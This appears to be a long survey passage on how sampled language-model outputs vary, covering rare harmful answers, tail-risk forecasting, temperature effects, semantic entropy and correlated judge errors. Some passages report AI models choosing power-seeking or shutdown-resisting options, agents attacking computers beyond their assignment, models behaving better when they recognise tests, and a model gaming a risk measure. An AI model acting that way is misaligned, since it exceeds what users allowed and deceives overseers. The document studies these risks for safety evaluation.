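Different prompts have different failure rates, but the rule still works for the average rate if the developer draws the prompts at random from real use. An average rate of 1% could mean that every prompt gets a harmful answer one time in a hundred, or that one prompt in a hundred gets one every time. Sampling one answer per prompt can't distinguish these cases, but it gives the most precise average for a fixed number of answers. Sampling each prompt repeatedly is therefore most useful when someone needs to know whether a particular request is safe.

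The judge's errors matter more as harmful answers become rarer. Suppose a million answers include 100 harmful ones, and the judge catches them all but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless answers. About 1,000 of its roughly 1,100 flags are then false alarms.

The assumption about real use is the hardest to meet because attackers change their wording after a refusal, and users find purposes that the testers didn't think of.

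### Requests refused in some samples and answered in others

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals change. Four open models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28% of the requests got more than one label across its 20 answers.

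The table shows the share of requests whose label changed among the five answers at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Some of the changes at temperature 0 come from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, but for nine of those requests the judge didn't give all five answers the same label. The other changes in that row come from a mix of judge errors and the rounding effects that make greedy decoding vary between runs.

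Many of the other changes are less alarming than a switch from refusing to complying. If partial help counts as a refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Consistency also varies by subject. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label for 89% of requests for copyrighted text, 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. These categories are rough because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword. Much of the inconsistency therefore arises where the line between acceptable and harmful is unclear, as with copyright, but it also occurs in requests about hacking.

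Larsen also asked how many answers a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from one answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. The match rate rose to 95.1% with three answers and 97.8% with ten. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt for a benchmark and at least ten for a decision about deployment.

Those sample sizes are too small for finding rare harmful answers, because the majority label doesn't reflect them. If a request gets 19 refusals and one harmful answer, its majority label is "refusal", so a tester who sees only refusals matches the label but misses the harm. When a failure occurs 5% of the time, a tester who samples ten answers has a 40% chance of seeing it, and needs 59 answers for a 95% chance.

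In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1. The requests were plain, with no attempt to trick the model. The table compares those samples with a single greedy answer.

| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
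| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many answers, even a very accurate judge could produce this effect through false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. Olmo 3's result limits how much false alarms can explain. Its figure was 17.9%, and a constant false-alarm rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have pushed it higher even if no answers were harmful. A rate of 1 in 50,000 can't explain the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the judge may make more mistakes on one model's style than on another's, so people should check a sample of the flagged answers.

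The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more. A developer who compares models using one answer per request could therefore choose the wrong one for a service that receives millions of requests.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

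Because no company can run a billion tests before a release, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the AI company Anthropic, extrapolates from a small test to a larger number of uses. The method works because some prompts are more likely than others to get a harmful answer, even when none has gotten one yet. The researchers measure the probability of a harmful answer to each test prompt, however small, and look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

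Suppose a developer measures 1,000 prompts and finds the levels in the first two rows of this table. (The figures are invented.)

| Number of prompts | Probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | forecast |

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 prompts gets a harmful answer about one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest of 10,000 prompts gets one about one time in 100 (10⁻²). The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts. A test with one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably find no harmful answers, yet if the pattern continues, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would get a harmful answer about one time in ten (10⁻¹).

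In the actual method, each prompt gets a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is its probability of a harmful answer. If *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, the researchers assume that for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores. Setting *S* to 1/*n* then gives the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

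The slope *a* is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. In the example, halving the exponent always adds ln 2 to the score, and multiplying the number of prompts by ten always adds ln 10 to ln *n*, so the points lie on a line. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three distributions, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces this line.

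#### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. In most tests, they measured the probability that a Claude model would produce one particular harmful text, which doesn't require sampling answers. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from much larger sets. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

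| Forecast | Error, line through highest scores | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen risk level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer overall, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method is clearly more accurate than the bell curve, but its average error is still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a figure of 86%, which applies to forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecast was too low in only 34% of cases, and it is safer for forecasts to be too high than too low.

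The forecast in the table's last row can be high even when no single request is very risky. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

Another experiment used multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as gaining power or resisting shutdown. The researchers varied the standing instructions that tell the model its job, and forecast the highest probability of the misaligned choice. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The gap was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no test instruction had made the model more likely than not to choose the misaligned option. The average errors there were 0.14 and 0.18. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does when it acts freely.

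The largest forecasts covered sets of requests at most a thousand times the size of the test set, far short of a billion uses. The test requests also came from the same source as the requests in the forecasts.

#### What has followed

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts flagged as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For the riskiest prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

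They trace the error to three causes. The first is random variation in the test prompts, which usually makes the forecast too high. The second is that the points may follow a curve instead of a line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a kind of prompt so rare that the test has no examples of it, which makes the forecast too low. For instance, if one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, so the forecast can't account for them, but ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. The third cause may explain why the forecasts tended to be too low for real prompts and too high for Anthropic's model-written requests, since real prompts probably include more unusual kinds.

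Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast fits it. In a game where a model must not reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures less likely. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a median factor of 3.3. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model could learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Their trained model never did this in over 8,000 longer samples per model, but a developer who uses the method should run a similar check.

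Other work reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the individual probabilities. The probability of one text is easy to compute, but it leaves out every other wording of the same harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimate the total with *importance sampling*. They draw answers from a version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000 of an answer. The estimate is therefore 50/1,000 divided by 500, or 0.01%. Five hundred samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

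The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the method needs both models' probabilities for every answer, so an outside tester who sees only a company's text output can't use it. Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of harm by several powers of ten. So a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to other wordings, and a developer still needs to test many prompts.

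Testing with prompts that resemble real traffic helps, but doesn't remove the problem of scale. OpenAI has a method that estimates how often behaviours occur under such prompts, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method also loses precision when the behaviours are rare enough.

### Agents that choose their own means

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps. A user might ask an agent to find out why a program keeps crashing without saying how to do it. Most ways of doing the job are harmless, but a few involve something the user never authorised, such as logging in with somebody else's password.

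Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong. If each step has a 0.1% chance of going beyond what the user allowed, a run of 200 steps has an 18% chance of doing so at least once. (This is the same formula, with steps in place of tests, and it again assumes independence.)

Suppose testers run an agent 100 times and find unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. If the runs repeated a few tasks many times, the uncertainty would be larger, because ten failures on one badly worded task are weaker evidence than ten failures on different tasks.

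Comparisons between models are uncertain for the same reason. Suppose two models are each run 50 times. The newer one attacks a computer outside its assignment in 15 runs, and the older one does so in 3. The observed rates are 30% and 6%, but the plausible ranges for the true rates are about 18 to 45% and 1 to 17%. The newer model is very probably worse, but it's unclear by how much.

If 30% and 6% are the true rates, a single run would miss the behaviour 70% of the time for the newer model and 94% for the older one. With 20 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 99.9% for the newer model but only 71% for the older one.

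Such rates are good evidence that a model sometimes does this without being told to, and they can be used to compare models given the same tasks under the same conditions. To estimate how often it will happen in use, a developer would also have to multiply the rate by the share of real runs that offer a similar opportunity and by the chance that the safeguards fail. If one real run in 10,000 offered the opportunity and safeguards stopped nine attempts in ten, a rate of 30% would mean about three successful attacks per million runs. Those two extra numbers are also invented, and the real ones are harder to measure than the rate.

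The real figure could also be higher than such a calculation suggests. Real tasks may be longer than test tasks or prompt unsanctioned actions in ways the testers didn't foresee, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A count of unsanctioned actions also doesn't show how serious they were, since reading one extra file and attacking a stranger's server would each count as one.

### Whether more variety means more harm

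Raising the temperature brings probabilities closer together, so it can make harmful answers more or less common, depending on how likely they were to begin with. Suppose a simplified model chooses between refusing and complying with its first token. If it complies with one harmful request 1% of the time at temperature 1, it complies 9% of the time at temperature 2. If it complies with another 90% of the time at temperature 1, that falls to 75% at temperature 2. Temperature 0, or greedy decoding, doesn't guarantee safety either, because the model would always refuse the first request but always comply with the second.

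Larsen found that higher temperatures made the labels less consistent, but full compliance was least common at temperature 1, where it made up 3.0% of answers. Larsen cautions that answers at that temperature may simply have been less coherent, and so less useful to someone with bad intentions.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested higher temperatures on seven open models. They used 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse, and drew ten answers to each at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. For prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% of the answers at temperature 2 were still refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model and prompt set, at least one of the ten answers was coherent and not a refusal.

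High temperatures weaken refusals, but these figures overstate the harm. Some of the prompts were harmless and the model had wrongly refused them, so answering them is an improvement. The missing 8.1% also includes answers that were nonsense. The failures probably cluster on certain prompts, since an 8.1% failure rate spread evenly would have affected 57% of the prompts at least once in ten answers.

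Howard and colleagues also looked at prompts that each model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the answers to these prompts were harmful, which they call a low risk. At that rate, a million uses would still produce roughly 10,000 harmful answers, although few products run at temperature 2 and ordinary users' prompts are less provocative than those in a safety test.

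Their remedy keeps refusals fixed while letting other answers vary. The software first generates the beginning of a greedy answer. If that beginning looks like a refusal, the user gets the complete greedy answer. Otherwise the software discards it and samples at the high temperature. This raised the share of refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3%, left at least 98.1% of the other prompts with their normal variety, and added 2 to 4% to the typical waiting time. The remedy can't help with a harmful request that the model would answer even under greedy decoding.

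A temperature test doesn't show whether prompts that ask for variety are safe, because those prompts change the answers in a different way. Zhang and colleagues tested the safety of verbalized sampling, which prompts a model for several answers with their probabilities, and report that it didn't reduce safety. The result of such a test can depend on whether it counts candidates or replies. If a reply had five candidates, each with an independent 1% chance of being harmful, 4.9% of replies would contain at least one harmful candidate. A developer who shows users the whole list should count a reply as harmful if any candidate is, and compare that rate with the rate for an ordinary request.

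Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* that more varied answers expose more failures and supply better material for correcting them. A developer can therefore test a model with more varied answers than the product will give, as long as nobody treats the failure rate in that test as the product's failure rate.

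## Using disagreement between answers to detect errors

Variation between samples occasionally produces a harmful answer, but it can also reveal a mistake. If a model has learned a person's birth date, ten samples should all give that date. If it is guessing, the samples will probably give several different dates, and a program can detect the disagreement without having the correct date.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a *confabulation* as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that something irrelevant, such as the random seed, determines its content. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The paper distinguishes confabulations from mistakes that a model makes every time,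 for example because its training data contained a common misconception. Disagreement between sampled answers can reveal a confabulation but not a consistent mistake.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Farquhar and colleagues' method first samples ten answers at temperature 1. The method checks an eleventh answer, sampled at temperature 0.1, which serves as the model's best attempt.

The program then groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other (*mutual entailment*) when read as a reply to the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other as replies to "What is the capital of France?", though "Paris" on its own would not imply the full sentence. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged whether one answer implied the other.

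The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups, which is the logarithm of the effective number of answers:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here *p*_c is the probability of group *c*. The program can calculate it from the model's probabilities for the sampled answers or use the share of samples in the group. Counting samples worked about as well, and it needs only the text of the answers.

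Suppose seven of ten samples give one birth date, two give another and one gives a third. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80, or about 2.2 effective answers. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A developer picks a threshold above which the system can decline to answer, warn the user or look the fact up.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple mathematics, with chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Semantic entropy was the best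 of the three, but it still ranked the wrong answer as more certain in about one pair in five.

Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without disagreeing. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers treated a claim as doubtful when the entropy of the answers, averaged across its questions, was high. This again worked better than asking the model directly.

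Grouping by mutual entailment can be too strict. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, the full date implied the year but not vice versa. The program therefore put the two answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any.

### Later measures

*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) addresses this problem by recording the logical relations between answers instead of sorting them into "same" and "different". For example, "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", so the two answers shouldn't count as disagreeing.

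Semantic entropy also doesn't depend on which answer the user will see. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a measure called CoCoA, which combines the model's confidence in its greedy answer with how much the samples differ from that answer. Other researchers have trained simple classifiers to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal state, which avoids drawing ten samples but requires access to that state.

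The newer measures improve on semantic entropy only slightly. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 measures on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. It scored each measure by how much the remaining answers improve as the system rejects those it rates most uncertain. A score of 0 means no better than rejecting at random, and 1 means rejecting wrong answers first. On questions with one right answer, semantic entropy scored 0.59, the best version of CoCoA scored 0.61, and Semantic Density scored highest at 0.64. Semantic Density no longer scored highest when several answers could be right.

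### Majority voting

A program can also use the samples to choose an answer. In *majority voting*, also called *self-consistency*, it draws several samples, extracts the final answer from each, merges answers that mean the same thing, and returns the most common one. This method suits mathematics, where the reasoning may differ between samples but the final numbers are easy to compare.

Voting helps only when the right answer is the model's most likely one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over 11 samples is right 75% of the time. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 25% of the time, and drawing more samples lowers its accuracy further.

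If 40% of samples give the right answer and the rest are scattered among many wrong ones, the right answer will usually win the vote without a majority. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that when base models reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, although it often won by a small margin. Semantic entropy would flag a question with such scattered answers as uncertain, even though the most common answer is right.

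Voting also helps only when the samples vary. Karouzos and colleagues found that every Olmo 3 version they tested got at least one of 16 samples right on 94 to 97% of GSM8K problems. They argue that post-training limits voting because a fully post-trained model's 16 solutions contain hardly more variety than a single solution. But their measure of variety compares whole solutions, whereas a vote depends only on the final answers. A developer can check whether voting helps by comparing its accuracy with that of a single sample.

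### When several answers are right

Suppose ten answers to "Name a US state" name five states twice each. All ten are correct, but their semantic entropy is 1.61, double the 0.80 for the birth date. Rejecting answers whose entropy is above 1 would therefore rule out the states and keep the birth date, even though three of the ten birth date samples contradict the other seven.

The two scores reflect different kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing knowledge, so better training or a reference book can reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from the question itself, which has more than one possible answer however much the model has learned. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two medical questions. The question of which hormone someone with type 1 diabetes lacks has one answer, insulin, while the question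 of which medicine to take for type 2 diabetes has several.

They write *p*\* for the true distribution over answers and *p* for the model's, and divide the total uncertainty into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{open question}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{missing knowledge}}$$

*H* is the entropy, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability.

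| What is true | Entropy of the model's answers | Open question | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers are equally good | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Only one is right | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The model's answers are the same in both rows, so no calculation based on them alone can tell the cases apart. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any output distribution. Combining several models has the same problem. If five models each always name a different state, they disagree as much as possible, yet their combined answers are evenly spread over five correct ones.

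The proof also explains why semantic entropy did well in its original tests, where the questions were meant to have one right answer. If a model spreads its probability evenly over five answers and only one can be right, the right one has a probability of 20%. High entropy on such questions must therefore mean that the model lacks knowledge. Low entropy is weaker evidence, because a model can put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. The researchers can show only that this is rare if the model is accurate on average.

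#### Tests on open and ambiguous questions

To measure the two parts separately, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known *p*\*. They estimated it by counting how often each answer appeared with the question's subject in a body of text. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so their estimate of *p*\* is 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. On such questions, existing measures did little better than chance at estimating missing knowledge.

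This is a demanding definition of knowledge. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time is always right, yet its KL divergence from those proportions is about 0.9. Under this definition, it knows less than a model that gets a question with one right answer wrong half the time. A narrow output distribution counts as missing knowledge even if the model could name both princesses when asked. The near-chance results therefore don't show that the measures are useless for finding wrong answers.

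Goloburda and colleagues tested that more directly. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. For example, they changed a question about both main factions in the English Civil War into "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" and accepted either faction. For vague questions, they counted only a request for clarification as correct.

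| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Number of groups by meaning | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Every measure got worse when several answers were right, but none fell to zero, so disagreement still gives some information about errors on open questions. Stated confidence worsened the most on average, though it held up well for GPT-4.1 and failed badly for Llama 3.3 70B. The study covers short factual questions and leaves out reasoning models, for which the results could differ.

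Vague questions cause the opposite error. A model usually picks one reading without mentioning the others and answers it consistently. If a model is asked who was president of the United States in 2025 and all ten sampled answers are "Donald Trump", the entropy is zero, although the question has two correct answers. The models in the study almost never asked for clarification. Because a model that picks one reading treats an ambiguous question like an ordinary question with one answer, this may also explain why ambiguous questions hurt uncertainty measures much less than questions with several right answers did in *MAQA* (2024), an earlier test.

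### Clarifying the question first

One remedy is to spell out the possible readings before sampling any answers. A model writes several clarified versions of the question, and the program samples answers to each. As *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the entropy of all the answers then splits into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid X)}_{\text{between readings}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C[H(Y \mid X, C)]}_{\text{within readings}}$$

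*X* is the question, *C* is a clarified version of it, and *Y* is the answer. The *mutual information I* measures how much the answer depends on which clarified version is used. The method attributes this part of the uncertainty to ambiguity and the rest to missing knowledge.

For the president question, one clarified version could specify the days before 20 January and another the days after. If all the answers to the first are "Joe Biden" and all the answers to the second are "Donald Trump", the combined entropy is 0.69 and the entropy within each reading is zero, so the method correctly attributes the disagreement to the question's ambiguity. Clarifying the birth date question changes nothing, so its entropy of 0.80 remains within a single reading, which is a sign that the model is guessing.

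"Name a US state" has only one reading, so the method would also attribute the whole 1.61 for US states to missing knowledge. Clarifying the input therefore works for ambiguous questions but not for clear questions with several right answers.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* also describes another method, which prompts the model repeatedly and measures how much its answers depend on one another. The score is zero if the answers are independent. A model that has learned all the states should be able to answer "Ohio" whether or not "Texas" came before, while a model that is guessing may be influenced by its earlier guess. But a model asked for another state may also avoid repeating itself, which makes its answers depend on one another even if it knows all the states.

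For short factual answers, a simpler option is to turn each answer into a question with one right answer. A program could ask the model "Is Ohio a US state?" several times and compute the entropy of the replies. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar method for biographies, but none of these studies tested it on open questions.

All of these methods require extra calls to the model. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which covers vague medical questions, argues that existing ways of isolating ambiguity are too slow for systems that must reply quickly. A developer might therefore use these methods only when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

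### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

If all ten samples give the same birth date, the semantic entropy is zero whether that date is right or wrong. Narrowing a model's output distribution can therefore make a wrong guess look confident and harder to detect. Suppose a base model gives four dates with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and the one with 30% is correct. If post-training sharpens the distribution until the first date has 99%, all ten samples will usually give that date, and neither entropy nor voting will reveal the mistake.

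Nakkiran and colleagues measured how post-training changes the relation between agreement and accuracy. They sampled 50 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families and grouped the answers by meaning. A model is *semantically calibrated* if its most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where 70% of its answers agree, and likewise for other percentages. Nearly all the base models were close to calibrated when they answered directly, including some with less than a billion parameters.

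The researchers attribute base models' calibration to pretraining, which penalises misplaced confidence. If a base model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, shifting some probability to other answers would lower its training loss. Pretraining can make this correction if the model can predict which answer it is likely to give before it starts writing. It usually can't when it has to reason through a problem first, and the researchers found that calibration often broke down on mathematics.

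Training for reward doesn't impose the same penalty, and many of the post-trained models gave answers that agreed with each other more often than they were right. In one series built on Mistral 7B, the base model and the version trained by imitation were better calibrated, while the version also trained with DPO was badly overconfident. A detector can still work on a poorly calibrated model if wrong answers produce slightly more disagreement than right ones, because a developer can choose a lower threshold, but no threshold will separate them if both have an entropy of zero.

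*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) counted how often that happens on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. All ten samples fell into a single group for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and for 28.5% with the assistant version. Semantic entropy gives every one of these questions the same score, so its AUROC on them is 0.5.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method and the rule for grouping answers. All the samples agreed on 5.5% of questions for Llama 3.2 3B, 4.0% for Zephyr (a DPO-trained model based on Mistral 7B) and 0.5% for Tulu 3. In Liu's main test, the share was 40% when the program grouped answers by shared words and 79% when it used embeddings. These shares include questions that every sample answered correctly, so they show how often semantic entropy gives no information, not how often models repeat a mistake.

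TruthfulQA is also an especially hard case, because a model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it consistently. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect even base models to be calibrated on it. Post-training can disable the detector, but often doesn't. The chat models in Farquhar and colleagues' study had also been post-trained, and semantic entropy still reached 0.79 on ordinary questions.

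Some measures estimate uncertainty within a single answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) replaces probabilities with the raw scores a model computes for its tokens, so five identical wrong answers no longer automatically count as certain. Liu used *token entropy*, the spread of the model's probabilities for each next token. On questions where all the samples agreed, token entropy detected errors with an AUROC of about 0.60, better than chance but too weak to rely on. The AUROC was higher on school mathematics, at 0.72. When the system answered only the half of the questions with the lowest token entropy, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2%.

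### Asking several models

A second model may catch an error that the first makes every time, provided the second doesn't make it too. Suppose three models each judge whether an answer is right, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single model.

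| Errors of the three checkers | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.21 | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

The middle row shows the case where the checkers share one verdict 21% of the time and judge independently otherwise. People are most likely to trust unanimous verdicts, and even this modest correlation makes a unanimous mistake about 22 times as common as it would be with independent checkers.

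#### How often models make the same mistake

Models that write similar stories or metaphors may not make the same factual errors, so researchers measure shared errors separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly.

| Set of results | Number of models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong choices |
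|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that also considers the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

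The comparison with random choices probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, so two people who both got a question wrong would also agree more than a third of the time. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise agreement, since good models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. Such mistakes could explain part of the higher agreement among accurate models. Whatever the cause, a second model used to check the first will often miss its error.

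### One model as the judge of another

A shared mistake can raise a model's test score. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a judge model answered the questions itself and marked other models right when they gave the same answer. As an invented example, suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60, with 55 that both get right and 15 that both get wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 15, the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 of the weaker model's answers as right, four too many. If their wrong answers matched only a third of the time, the total would be 60, which happens to be correct.

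By contrast, a judge underrates a model better than itself, because it marks the model's correct answers wrong when they contradict its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues found both effects, and some judges considerably overrated models from their own company. The effect may be smaller when the judge has a reliable reference answer.

Larger panels help less than their size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, and estimate that the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for averaging correlated measurements gives the same figure:

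$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

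Using a different kind of judge may not prevent shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that they tended to make the same mistakes. Switching to each company's more advanced models didn't remove the correlation. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't show which are responsible. If a human rating is wrong, every judge that disagrees with it appears to make the same mistake, so some of the measured correlation may come from errors in the ratings.

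Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to estimate how accurate each judge is and which mistakes they share. The developer should also use those examples to choose the voting rule before applying it to new data, because the best rule depends on whether most judges share an error or only a few do. A second judge that makes different mistakes from the first may be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that makes the same mistakes. For safety tests, the trusted examples should include harmful answers that the first judge missed, because adding judges that miss the same answers would make the verdict look more certain without catching any more of them.

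## Assessing what repeated answers do to users, security and later models

Repeated answers can do harm even when no single answer is wrong. If forty people get the same decent story idea from a model, each may be satisfied, but an editor who receives it from all of them won't be. Repetition can also make generated passwords easier to guess, and it can make later models less varied if they are trained on the repeated answers.

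### What writers gain and what groups lose

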